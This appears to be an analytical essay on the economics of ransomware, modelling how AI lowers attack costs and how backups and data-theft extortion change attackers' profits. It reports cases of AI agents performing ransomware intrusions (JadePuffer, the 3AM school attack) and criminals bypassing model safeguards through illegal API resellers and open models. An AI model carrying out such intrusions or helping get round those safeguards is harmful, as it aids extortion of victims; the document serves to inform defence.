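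A model that scores perfectly on one range can still fail elsewhere. In *FrontierCyber*, a test by the company Irregular, models attack real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium, 39 per cent of the hard and none of the hardest group, labelled Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent in each of the first three groups. In a separate test of complete attacks, where a model must plan and recover from failures, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

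The price of finding a single flaw has fallen even faster. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a trial in which the company asked seven publicly available models to find one serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The flaw was not in the models' training data. An early attempt ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells automated searches for flaws, so it has an interest in such results, and one flaw is a small sample. A browser flaw is also only a possible way in, and the attacker still has to carry out the rest of the attack.

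### Evidence from real attacks

JadePuffer, an attack Sysdig documented in July 2026, is the clearest known case of ransomware in which a model did the technical work. Сизов recounts that the agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and left a Bitcoin address for the ransom. Comments throughout the agent's code explained its reasoning, which is good evidence that a model was choosing the commands. Sysdig found keys for several companies' AI services in the attack, but Clark later said that the agent had stolen them from the victim and that they did not show which model was behind it. Stolen keys like these can let a criminal run a model at someone else's expense.

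JadePuffer shows that a model can carry out an attack on a real victim, but not that the attack makes money. *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the attack lost the data it encrypted. A victim who paid could therefore not have recovered it. If an attacker often loses victims' data, victims will learn not to pay, so automation that saves labour can also make payment less likely.

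The evidence that AI was used in the 3AM attack on British schools in September 2026 is indirect. Baciu inferred it from the attacker's timing. On 13 September the attacker repeated a failed command after 41 seconds, changed one detail after another 49 seconds, and rewrote the whole command for a different tool 47 seconds later. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small correction. Over nine retries the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however large the change, while moving to a new task took minutes. Some commands also contained mistakes typical of a model working from memory, and the attacker's scripts came in neatly numbered revisions.

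Baciu concludes that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. The model seems to have been most useful for linking the networks of separate schools, a repetitive job in which each error message helps identify the next correction. The attacker used no new tools. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so Baciu cannot say which model was involved or whether a person was copying its suggestions by hand. If so, the attacker still spent hours at the keyboard, and the model may have reduced the skill needed more than the time.

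Government reports are broader but less detailed. In September 2026 software makers were repairing flaws at a record rate, but security agencies had yet to see a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported intrusions with frameworks that let a model operate hacking tools, originally meant for security testers. NCSC found the frameworks fast, thorough and cheap to run at scale, though they gave attackers no ability that a typical criminal lacked (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This description fits a fall in cost better than a large gain in what attackers can do, but it covers cyberattacks of all kinds, and NCSC did not say how many involved ransomware.

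In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gave a much larger number. "Linked" could cover all three of Bitdefender's classes. It applies to a group that saves a few minutes by asking a chatbot to polish a phishing email, and also to one that may save days of skilled work by having a model run the entire intrusion. Estimating the cost of an attack would require knowing how many attacks belong to each class, which the 84% figure doesn't show.

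AI probably ran far fewer than 84 per cent of attacks. In September, Bitdefender called the 3AM intrusion the first hybrid of its kind that it had investigated. If models were already running most ransomware attacks, a security company would very likely have investigated one sooner. The figure may be a fair measure of how many criminals use AI for any purpose.

### What a lower cost does to one attempt

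If AI cut the attack cost to a hundredth of Galinkin's figure, from $4,200 to $42, and changed nothing else, the average profit per attempt in his lower case would rise by only 8.8 per cent, from $47,330 to $51,488.

The break-even payment falls a hundredfold, from $13,889 to $139. The break-even payment probability falls by the same factor, from 4.56 to 0.046 per cent, so the attacker covers his costs if about one victim in 2,200 pays the average ransom.

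At current prices, an attack costs $607, of which $439 is the average price of access and $168 is the cost of the median Zero Energy run. This excludes tools, bargaining and the risk of arrest. At that cost, the break-even payment is about $2,000 and the break-even payment probability is 0.66 per cent. A cost of $42 is hypothetical and would require a cheaper model and almost free access, perhaps because the model gains access itself.

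The next table applies all three costs to victims of different sizes, using Galinkin's success rate and payment probability. The middle row uses $10,000 because it was the most common payment in Sophos' 2021 survey.

| Ransom if the victim pays | Profit at a cost of $4,200 | Profit at $607 | Profit at $42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$3,898 | −$305 | $260 |
| $10,000 | −$1,176 | $2,417 | $2,982 |
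| $170,404 | $47,330 | $50,923 | $51,488 |

At the old cost, an attacker loses money on average when he attacks a firm that would pay $10,000. With AI lowering the cost to $607, he makes an average profit of $2,417, so the cost of an attack no longer protects the firm. That cost never deterred attackers much from a firm that would pay $170,404, so AI makes little difference to whether attacking it is worthwhile.

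The same applies to refusing to pay. With a $10,000 ransom and a cost of $4,200, the attacker breaks even only if 78 per cent of victims pay. If the cost falls to $607, he needs 11 per cent to pay, and at $42 he needs less than 1 per cent. Fairly modest resistance used to make small firms unprofitable to attack, but it no longer does.

The table ignores possible differences between small and large firms. Small firms may have weaker defences, which would raise the success rate, or less money to pay a ransom. Some attackers also risk arrest, and AI does not remove that risk. If it is equivalent to a cost of $10,000 per attempt, as in the earlier example, cutting the other costs from $4,200 to $42 lowers the total only from $14,200 to $10,042. The break-even payment is then still about $33,000, so most small victims are not worth attacking. The table is therefore most accurate for attackers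 who live where nobody will arrest them.

### What could slow the fall in cost

The companies that run the strongest models try to stop criminals from using them. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that it offers a less restricted version only to approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. AISI's results therefore don't show how much the public version would help a criminal. But the attackers NCSC has observed use "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to commercial models in violation of the companies' rules.

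Safeguards can still make attacks more expensive. If a reseller charged ten times the normal rate, the model would cost the attacker $1,680 per attack instead of $168. With access at its average price of $439, the attacker's profit from a $170,404 victim would fall by only 3 per cent, but the break-even payment would rise from about $2,000 to $7,000. Imperfect safeguards may therefore help small organisations more than large ones, which would be attacked anyway.

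Downloadable models weaken this brake, because anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's supervision. They trail the best commercial models, which delays criminals' access to some abilities but does not permanently limit who can attack cheaply. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap in hacking ability was six to ten months. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but warned that this result did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps in ability, starting with Mythos Preview. If the 2025 gap still held, a downloadable model that matched GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November 2026, would arrive between about May and September 2027.

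Defenders have AI too, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates, which should close some of the routes attackers use, although a fix helps only the organisations that install it.

For now, the attackers' own tools may help defenders more, because NCSC finds that AI-operated intrusions are noisy and so easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be quieter. Detection lowers the success rate. An attacker using a model that costs $42 per attempt has to succeed in at least 49.6 per cent of attempts to make as much profit from an average victim as an attacker who spends $4,200 and succeeds in 54 per cent. If defenders stopped half of the AI-operated intrusions that would otherwise succeed,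 the average profit from using the model would be $25,723, little more than half of what the attacker who spends $4,200 makes. But the same defence would still leave the model's user an average profit of $1,470 from each victim who would pay $10,000, whom the other attacker could not attack profitably.

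## How far backups lower the chance of payment

AI makes an intrusion cheaper for the attacker, but the victim still has to decide whether the decryption key is worth the ransom. A backup reduces the key's value only if it works, and reduces it more the faster it can be restored.

### What the key is worth to the victim

A company that considers only money will pay a ransom if it is smaller than what the decryption key would save. A hypothetical company loses $50,000 for each day it cannot operate. With the key, it resumes work in eight days, the average for clients of the negotiating firm Coveware, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, published by Coveware's owner, Veeam. Without the key or a backup, it needs 30 days to rebuild its systems, so the key saves 22 days and is worth up to $1.1 million. If the company can restore everything from a backup in ten days, the key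 saves only two days and is worth up to $100,000. Paying a ransom of $170,404, the lower of Galinkin's two figures, would make sense in the first case but not in the second.

If restoring the backup takes 20 days instead of ten, the key is worth up to $600,000, so the company has a reason to pay even though it could recover every file itself. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that slow restoration was the main reason victims with reliable backups still paid. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft said that many had never tested how long restoration would take, and some learned only after the attack that downloading their backups would take three months. Bill Siegel, Coveware's chief executive, described a victim with 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) stored 30 miles away who calculates that restoring it would take 69 years, which implies a connection of about 184 megabits a second.

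Before restoring anything, the victim has to make sure that the intruder is gone and the backups are clean. Veeam says this takes four or five days, sometimes longer. These checks delay recovery from a backup, but a company that pays for the decryption key also has to remove the intruder.

A decryption key may restore less data than the victim hopes. In Veeam's own 2025 research, only 10 per cent of organisations that paid recovered more than 90 per cent of their data, and most recovered less than half. Veeam sells backup software, and its results are much worse than those in the records of Meurs and colleagues, where 11 of 119 paying victims received no key or a faulty one. The two sets of results are not quite comparable, because a working key can still leave some files damaged, especially those that were open when the encryption started. A victim who doubts that the key will restore the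 data should offer less for it.

In Sophos' 2026 survey, 72 per cent of state and local governments whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, compared with 32 per cent of retailers. Sophos suggests that public bodies face more pressure to restore services quickly.

Comparisons with other victims can mislead companies deciding whether to pay. In 2023, one casino company reportedly paid attackers $15 million, while another refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of disruption. Ray Umerley, Coveware's chief information security officer, says executives still cite these cases as proof that paying is cheaper. But the attackers had encrypted different systems and stolen different data, and the second company would have lost some of that money even with a decryption key.

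Cost is not the only reason victims refuse to pay. Meurs and colleagues describe a company without backups that paid €10,000, after which the attacker demanded about €1.3 million more, at €10,000 per server. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery instead. It had little reason to expect the attacker to keep a second deal after breaking the first.

### Owning a backup and being able to use it

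Only some backups work when the victim needs them. The overall payment probability therefore depends on four numbers: the share of victims with off-site backups (b), the chance that such a backup is recoverable (r), and the payment probabilities with and without a recoverable backup (q₁ and q₀):

q = b × r × q₁ + (1 − b × r) × q₀

A victim whose backup fails counts the same as a victim who never had one. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of victims without a recoverable backup pay and a tenth of those with one do. If 30 per cent of victims have a recoverable backup, the payment probability is

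0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38.

If the share doubles to 60 per cent, the payment probability falls to 0.26. With Galinkin's success rate and lower payment, this reduces the attacker's profit by about $11,000 per attempt, or about a third, whether or not AI has lowered the cost of an attempt. The profit falls from $30,767 to $19,725 if an attempt costs $4,200, and from $34,360 to $23,318 if AI has reduced the cost to $607.

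Under the formula, a tenth of victims would still pay even if all of them had a recoverable backup. If each attempt costs $607, an attacker needs only 0.66 per cent of victims to pay an average ransom to break even, so backups alone would not make these attacks unprofitable. They could do so for ransoms of $10,000, where the break-even rate is about 11 per cent, but not if an attempt cost only $42.

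Because the formula multiplies b by r, more backups help little if most of them fail. If 90 per cent of victims had an off-site backup but only half of these worked, 45 per cent of victims could recover. Getting 80 per cent of the existing backups to work would raise that to 72 per cent.

Failed backups seem to account for a large share of payments. Veeam attributes two-thirds of its clients' decisions to pay to unavailable backups. Most of these victims had backups, but often the settings had drifted over the years or nobody had updated the recovery plan. Krebs on Security describes other failures. Some victims encrypted their off-site copies but kept the only key on the network that the attackers locked. Others had an intact backup, but the attackers had encrypted the program needed to restore it.

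Distance may make a backup harder to maintain. Meurs and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the insurer At-Bay in which off-site backups had "the highest failure rate (55% compared to 80% for cloud)". Those percentages make sense only as success rates. If so, and if every victim had that type of backup, the illustrative probability of payment would be 28 per cent with off-site backups and 18 per cent with cloud backups. Many cloud backups are also off-site in the ordinary sense, so the comparison is between ways of running a backup, which differ in more than physical separation.

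### Evidence from Dutch police records

Meurs and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether victims with working backups pay less often. They combined attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2023 with cases from an incident-response firm. After removing duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals, they had 481 incidents. The victim paid in 119 of these (24.7 per cent).

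They sorted the victims' backups into four groups: none, unrecoverable, partly recoverable and fully recoverable. They ran a separate regression for each of the first five decisions in a negotiation, adding more characteristics of the victim and the bargaining at each stage. For the four yes-or-no decisions, the table compares each group with victims who had no backups. A negative number means the event was less likely. The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least this large if none existed.

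| Backups | Attacker willing to bargain | Victim bargains | Attacker offers a discount | Victim pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully recoverable | +0.72 (0.029) | −1.60 (0.007) | −2.15 (0.033) | −2.47 (0.002) |
| Partly recoverable | +0.91 (0.010) | −0.82 (0.127) | +0.14 (0.875) | −0.84 (0.246) |
| Unrecoverable | +0.86 (0.015) | +0.10 (0.831) | +0.36 (0.648) | +0.61 (0.353) |

These are probit coefficients, which measure a shift along a bell curve, so the effect in percentage points depends on the victim's initial chance of paying. A shift of −2.47 would reduce a 50 per cent chance to less than 1 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance to about 12 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a p-value that implies a 95 per cent range from about −0.9 to −4.0. A shift of −0.9 would reduce a 50 per cent chance only to 18 per cent.

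Meurs and colleagues conclude that partial or broken backups "provide no benefit over no backups". Their results do not establish this for partial backups. The estimate of −0.84 would lower a victim's chance of paying from 50 to 20 per cent, but it is so uncertain that the true effect could be much larger or zero. Being able to restore half of the files probably helps a victim somewhat, and the sample may have been too small to measure how much.

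Victims with recoverable backups also received fewer discounts. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a victim who can recover without paying should be able to bargain for a lower price. These victims probably received fewer discounts because they seldom started bargaining.

The payment regression controls for whether the victim bargained (coefficient +4.80). Backups make bargaining less likely, so the backup coefficient of −2.47 may leave out part of their effect. Controlling for bargaining can also distort the estimate, because bargaining happens after the victim has checked the backups. The true effect is therefore hard to infer from this coefficient.

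### Why backups may get too much credit

This is an association, as Meurs and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody assigned backups to companies at random. A company that maintains and tests its backups probably also has better security staff and more orderly systems, and may notice an intruder sooner. Those advantages would reduce the damage and give the company less reason to pay, even if its backups were no better than anyone else's.

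The first column of the table suggests that such differences exist. Attackers were more willing to bargain with victims who had any kind of backup, even a useless one, than with victims who had none. A useless backup can hardly make attackers more willing to bargain, so victims with backups probably differed in some other way. The researchers suggest that organisations with backups had larger systems or more valuable data.

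The way investigators classify backups may make the effect look larger than it is. A victim who refuses to pay has a strong reason to get the backups working, and if he succeeds, investigators will record them as recoverable. A victim who pays on the second day may never find out whether his backups would have worked.

Companies attacked twice offer a slightly better comparison, because the victim is the same both times. Seven did not pay after the second attack, and at least two of them had invested in better backups after the first. Another seven did pay, and most of these said that they had not divided their networks into separate sections, which let the attackers find the backups and encrypt or delete them. Both groups are small, but their accounts fit the idea that being able to recover data directly affects whether a victim pays.

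The sample also leaves out many victims. Companies that report an attack to the police or hire an incident-response firm tend to be larger and better resourced than those that don't. The newest cases are from early 2023. The finding that backups make payment less likely is still believable, because a working backup removes the main reason to buy a decryption key, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

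The same regressions weaken Galinkin's argument about insurance, since insured victims in the Dutch records were not significantly more likely to pay. Insurance can cover lost revenue as well as ransoms, which makes both paying and refusing easier.

### Longer chats and automated bargaining

Meurs and colleagues collected 237 chats between victims and 23 ransomware groups. Victims who exchanged more messages paid more often. The share who paid rose from zero in the shortest chats to 4.5 per cent at 11 to 25 messages, 20 per cent at 26 to 50 and 44 per cent at 51 to 100, then levelled off at 45 per cent in longer chats. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the first demand and the size of the discount.

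Victims may chat longer because they have already decided to pay. They have to discuss the price, the sample files and the transfer, and will need instructions for the decryption program afterwards. Victims who only want to know what the attackers took can leave after a few messages. If this explains why longer chats go with payment, a language model that simply wrote more would not persuade those victims to pay, but if longer chats cause payment, a model that can write messages at almost no cost could be very profitable.

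By contrast, victims in the police and incident-response records who negotiated over more days were less likely to pay (−1.63, p = 0.012). Umerley has noticed that as an interruption continues, victims learn what they have lost and find other ways to recover it. An automated negotiator that answered at once could fit the same number of messages into fewer days, leaving the victim less time to discover that the backups work. This is a more plausible advantage than extra messages, although the victim's lawyers and executives cause much of the delay.

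Flexible pricing might also bring in more payments. In the LockBit 3.0 chats, discounts averaged 7.7 per cent and 6.7 per cent of victims paid. The groups Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22 to 41 per cent, and 31 to 35 per cent of their victims paid. The groups may have had different victims, so the discounts may not explain the difference in payment rates. In the regression, which controlled for the number of messages, the size of a discount did not predict payment.

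*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* found that victims paid more often after a high opening demand followed by a discount than after a low fixed price. Victims rarely paid fixed demands below €10,000. The researchers attribute this to selection, since attackers bargain with victims who have money and value their data. A low ransom may therefore not bring a high payment rate from small firms. Cheap automation could let attackers bargain with these firms too, but the firms would still have the same reasons for not paying.

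Two of the 87 chats that ended within 25 messages led to payment. If automated bargaining raised that share to 10 per cent and changed nothing else, the overall payment rate would rise from about 22 to 25 per cent. In Galinkin's lower case, each percentage point is worth about $920 per attempt, so the attacker would gain about $2,600.

Cheap automated bargaining could also lead some victims with backups to pay. In the earlier example, a company that could restore its files in ten days would still pay up to $100,000 to save two days. A human attacker might refuse to go that low or give up before finding the right price, while a model could keep lowering its demand. That would make victims with recoverable backups more likely to pay but reduce the average payment. It would work only on victims who answered the attacker, and in the Dutch records, those with recoverable backups usually did not.

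### Why surveys and casework disagree

The newest figures for payment rates differ widely. In Sophos' surveys, the share of victims who paid fell only from 49 to 48 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while the share who restored data from backups rose from 54 to 66 per cent. Coveware's clients paid in only 19 per cent of cases in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest rate Coveware had recorded, according to that quarter's edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026).

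Sophos runs its surveys early in the year and asks about the previous 12 months, so its results are best compared with Coveware's average for the year before each survey.

| Year of most attacks | Sophos: restored from backups | Sophos: paid | Coveware: paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 56% | 26% | 77% |
| 2020 | 57% | 32% | 70% |
| 2021 | 73% | 46% | 49% |
| 2022 | 70% | 46% | 41% |
| 2023 | 68% | 56% | 37% |
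| 2024 | 54% | 49% | 30% |
| 2025 | 66% | 48% | 24% |

Coveware's payment rate has fallen every year, while Sophos' has nearly doubled since its series began. Anyone who argues that victims have learned to refuse to pay is relying on casework like Coveware's rather than on the largest survey.

Sophos and Coveware count different groups of victims, which can explain part of the gap between Sophos' payment rate and Coveware's for the second quarter of 2026. Sophos counts only victims whose data was encrypted. Coveware also counts victims who faced only a threat to publish stolen files, and just 15 per cent of that group paid in the quarter. Data theft occurred in 76 per cent of Coveware's cases, so at most 76 per cent involved theft alone. Even if the share was that high, the remaining victims would have paid in about 32 per cent of cases, well below Sophos' 48 per cent.

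Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of all victims paid in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with about 25 per cent of victims of data theft alone. Theft-only cases therefore did not lower the overall rate. Attackers encrypted data in 68 per cent of cases. If the other 32 per cent were all data theft alone, only about 18 per cent of encryption victims paid.

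Most of the gap must therefore come from the samples. Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries, whether or not they had hired a negotiator. Coveware sees only organisations that asked it for help, and it advises them to start by assuming they will not pay. At least 42 per cent of its cases in the second quarter involved organisations outside Sophos' size range. Veeam itself warns that the casework is not representative. Sophos' respondents may include many who paid quickly without calling a specialist, but they may also remember the details less accurately than a firm that handled the payment.

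With Galinkin's success rate and lower payment, and a cost of $607 per attempt, the attacker's average profit per attempt is $16,876 if 19 per cent of victims pay and $43,562 if 48 per cent do. Both payment rates are far above break-even.

### Why payment hardly fell when backup use rose

Sophos let organisations choose more than one answer in its survey, so they could report both restoring from a backup and paying. The shares for the two answers, 66 and 48 per cent, add up to 114 per cent, but only 98 per cent of organisations recovered any data, so at least 16 per cent must have done both. An organisation might restore its email from a backup and buy the key for a database whose last good copy is a month old. In the formula, such a victim's chance of paying falls somewhere between q₁ and q₀.

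Backups may also have replaced other recovery methods rather than payment. If a company that would have rebuilt its files by hand in 2024 restored them from a backup in 2025, backup use rose without any effect on payment. Some victims who restored everything may still have paid to keep stolen files private. Attackers both encrypted and stole data in 16 per cent of all attacks in the survey, or about 29 per cent of those with encryption.

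The surveys could also have missed a modest fall. With 1,700 victims of encryption in the 2025 survey and 1,214 in 2026, the sampling error on the one-point change is about 3.7 points either way. If the 12-point rise in backup use came entirely from victims gaining a recoverable backup, the fall would be 4.8 points at the illustrative rates of 50 and 10 per cent. That is about the largest fall the surveys could have missed, so the effect was probably smaller than the illustration implies.

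Coveware does give backups part of the credit for its clients' refusals to pay. It thinks companies increasingly restore their systems without a decryption key because their backups are more reliable and they plan better for recovery. The payment rate rose to 23 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to a record low of 19 per cent before rising slightly in the third quarter. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of third-quarter incidents ended without payment.

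Backups cannot explain the whole fall since 2019, because the price also changed. Veeam reports that the average payment rose from $12,762 at the start of 2019 to $591,988 by the end of 2025, about 46 times as much. A company that would readily have paid the first sum may well refuse the second, whatever the state of its backups. The kinds of attack and the advice that victims receive have also changed.

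The average ransom payment at Cowbell, a cyber insurer, fell by about 44 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026). Cowbell's director of claims, Stephanie Hewerdine, named backups and response plans among the main reasons, but the company also credits its negotiators. The fall is in the size of payments, so backups may reduce an attacker's revenue even from victims who pay.

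### When attackers reach the backups

Backups cost attackers money, so attackers try to compromise them. Adam's *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* analyses a Sophos survey of 2,974 ransomware victims from early 2024. Attackers had tried to compromise the backups of 94 per cent of the victims, and 57 per cent of those attempts succeeded, so about 54 per cent of all the victims had compromised backups. In 2021, Wosar had called this kind of damage "still somewhat rare". Attackers may have improved since then, but a survey that counts any successful interference will also find more cases than a consultant who remembers only the backups that became useless.

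Among victims whose data the attackers encrypted, 67 per cent of those with compromised backups paid, compared with 36 per cent of those with intact backups. The median payment was $2 million with compromised backups and $1.06 million with intact ones. Victims with compromised backups paid 98 per cent of the demand on average, while those with intact backups bargained it down to 82 per cent. Within a week, 26 per cent of victims with compromised backups had fully recovered, compared with 46 per cent of those with intact backups.

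Some of this difference probably reflects weaker security in general. Attackers encrypted data at 85 per cent of the organisations with compromised backups and 52 per cent of the others, and Adam suggests that the first group may have had poorer defences at every stage. Even so, the figures point to a smaller benefit from backups than the illustration did. More than a third of victims with intact backups still paid, perhaps because restoring from an intact backup can be slow, incomplete or impossible.

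Attackers have also adapted to backups they cannot delete. According to Veeam, some now break in, quietly change the backup settings or make copies less frequent, and wait for older copies to expire. By the time they encrypt the data, the newest clean copy may be weeks old. A company with an unchangeable backup could still pay if the lost work were worth more than the ransom.

### Would a faster intruder ruin more backups?

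No study has yet compared how often backups survive AI-operated and human intrusions. The effect of AI probably depends on the type of backup. Speed helps the attacker when a backup stays connected to the network. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) reports that organisations that quickly stop an intruder from spreading tend to keep more ways to recover. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to compromise the network in the British test, so a company whose staff noticed on the second morning would have been too late. Veeam (2026) expects AI to shorten the time defenders have even before a break-in, because attackers can exploit newly discovered flaws sooner.

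A model may also search more thoroughly than a human attacker. Finding the backup server, its administrators' passwords and the instructions for using it takes patient reading, which models can do at little expense. The 3AM attacker who broke into British schools was interested in backup software.

Speed does little to help an attacker destroy a backup that is offline or can't be changed. If a company connects its backup drive for an hour each night, an intruder who finishes in 15 hours may never find it connected. An intruder who waits for the drive loses some of the advantage of speed. An AI model also can't make a 30-day lock on deletion expire sooner. Waiting costs a model less than a person because it needs no wages, but each extra day in the network gives someone another chance to notice it.

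A quick attack can leave the victim with more recent clean backups. If an intruder spends three weeks in a network, the newest copy that is certainly free of his tools may be three weeks old. If he spends 15 hours there, a copy from the day before is probably clean, and the victim loses little work by restoring it. Many other problems, such as a slow connection, a lost encryption key or a backup that stopped running, don't depend on the attacker's speed and hinder recovery just as much when the intruder is human.

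AI could therefore lower r for badly separated backups but change it little for well-separated ones. Suppose that models raised the success rate of attempts on backups from the 57 per cent in Adam's survey to 80 per cent. If encryption and payment rates within each group stayed the same, the probability of payment would rise from 56 to about 62 per cent. In Galinkin's lower case, that would add about $5,100 to the average profit per attempt, more than the $3,593 the attacker saves when the cost falls from $4,200 to $607. Against victims who pay large ransoms, an attacker would gain more from a model that was better at destroying backups than from one that only made the intrusion cheaper.

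## Extortion over stolen data

Even if a company restores its files from a backup, an attacker who has stolen a copy can still demand money not to publish it.

### A key and a promise

A ransom may buy a decryption key, a promise not to release the stolen data, or both. The victim can test the key immediately on some files, but nobody can verify the promise, because an attacker who proves he deleted one copy may have kept another. Coveware's Ray Umerley tells clients to "be very careful with the word 'delete'", according to Veeam.

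Attackers can cheat more easily when a victim pays them to delete stolen data than when the victim pays for a decryption key. A victim who doesn't receive a working key soon knows, and negotiating firms can warn their other clients. If the group secretly keeps the stolen files, it may be years before anyone finds out, and meanwhile the group can sell them or demand a second payment.

Better backups are part of the reason attackers turned to this kind of extortion. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that as companies improved their backups, fewer of them paid, so attackers began stealing data to put pressure on victims who did not need a decryption key. This added expenses such as storage for the stolen files, websites on which to publish them, and people to phone and harass victims. But a group that only steals data avoids the work of spreading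 an encryption program through a network.

Attackers took data in 76 per cent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, the same share as in the third quarter of 2025. Encryption seems to be getting rarer. Coveware found encryption or other disruption in 42 per cent of the second-quarter cases, down from 58 per cent in the previous quarter. But this evidence is incomplete, because rebuilding a system can erase the traces. In the third quarter of 2025, Coveware found these traces in only 47 per cent of cases, although it confirmed encryption in nearly 90 per cent.

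### How theft limits the effect of backups

Let d be the share of an attacker's revenue that comes from threats to publish stolen data, with the remaining 1 − d coming from the sale of decryption keys. If backups halve the payments for keys and don't affect the payments to prevent publication, total revenue falls by a fraction (1 − d)/2. That is 50 per cent when d is zero, as in Galinkin's calculation, and 25 per cent when d is 0.5.

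The table applies this to Galinkin's lower case, in which an average attempt brings in $51,530, and uses the current estimate of $607 for the attack cost.

| Share of revenue from theft (d) | Revenue lost if payments for keys halve | Profit per attempt after that | Profit per attempt if payments for keys stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $25,158 | −$607 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | $31,599 | $12,276 |
| 0.5 | 25% | $38,041 | $25,158 |
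| 0.75 | 12.5% | $44,482 | $38,041 |

If attackers could sell only decryption keys, a recoverable backup in every company would put them out of business. Attackers who also steal data can continue without selling any keys, as long as payments to prevent publication cover the cost of the attack. At Galinkin's cost of $4,200, those payments must reach 8.2 per cent of the original revenue. At $607, they need to reach only 1.2 per cent, so cheaper attacks make it much harder to drive attackers out with backups alone.

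Revenue from decryption keys is hard to separate from revenue from stolen data, because a victim who faces both threats usually makes one payment. Suppose a company would pay up to $300,000 for a key and $100,000 for silence, and the attacker demands $250,000 for both. The company would pay if it had no backup, but with one it needs only the silence, so it refuses. If the attacker then settles for $100,000, the backup has cut his revenue by 60 per cent. If he holds out for $250,000, he gets nothing, losing even the $100,000 the company would have paid for silence. Automated bargaining would make a settlement more likely.

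### Few payers, large payments

Victims usually don't pay when the only threat is to publish stolen data. Among Coveware's clients who faced theft without encryption, 19 per cent paid in the third quarter of 2025, about 25 per cent in the fourth, and 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share Coveware had recorded. Coveware reports a slight rise in the third quarter of 2026, well within the usual variation.

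Attackers can still earn a lot if the few victims who pay hand over large sums. In the second quarter of 2026, the mean payment across all of Coveware's cases, with or without encryption, nearly tripled, while the median halved. Multiplying the mean payment by the share of victims who paid gives the attackers' average revenue per case. The first-quarter payments are calculated from the changes Coveware reported for the second quarter.

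| Quarter | Share who paid | Mean payment | Median payment | Revenue per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $376,941 | $140,000 | $87,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $591,988 | $325,000 | $118,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | $681,000 | $300,000 | $157,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 | $357,000 |
| Q3 2026 | about 20% | $1,025,278 | $400,000 | $205,000 |

Revenue per case was therefore highest in the quarter when the fewest victims paid. Half of that quarter's payments were $150,000 or less, so the larger half must have made up at least 95 per cent of the money. Coveware's percentages by industry and company size all fit a total of 99 cases, which would mean that about 19 victims paid some $36 million between them, a sum that just six settlements of $6 million each would account for.

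Coveware attributes the jump mainly to Silent Ransom, also called Luna Moth, a group that steals data without encrypting it. In *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026), the FBI warns that the group's members phone or email staff while posing as IT support, or send someone to the office to gain access to a computer. The group has concentrated on American law firms, whose files hold their clients' secrets. In *Seeking Counsel*, Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) counted dozens of American targets in law, finance and other professional services between January and May 2026.

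In early October 2026, an unknown person published thousands of the group's messages. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes how members tracked about 50 organisations like sales leads, from "chat" through "offer" and "contract" to "gold". The records of one negotiation start with an offer of $100,000, which a member mocked as "missing a zero", and end with a contract for $6 million. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) puts the alleged takings at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, an average of about $7.7 million each.

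These are the criminals' own figures, and Chainalysis could link only some of the cryptocurrency addresses in the leak to known Silent Ransom extortions. Another reason for caution is that a total of $207 million would equal a quarter of the $820 million that Chainalysis traced to all ransomware attackers in 2025. It is also hard to tell from the records how often victims pay, since firms that never answered may not appear in them.

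Even much smaller payments would make up for fewer victims paying. If 85 of 100 data theft victims refuse to pay, 14 pay $150,000 each and one pays $6 million, the attacker collects $8.1 million. If 48 of 100 encryption victims pay $150,000 each, the attacker collects $7.2 million.

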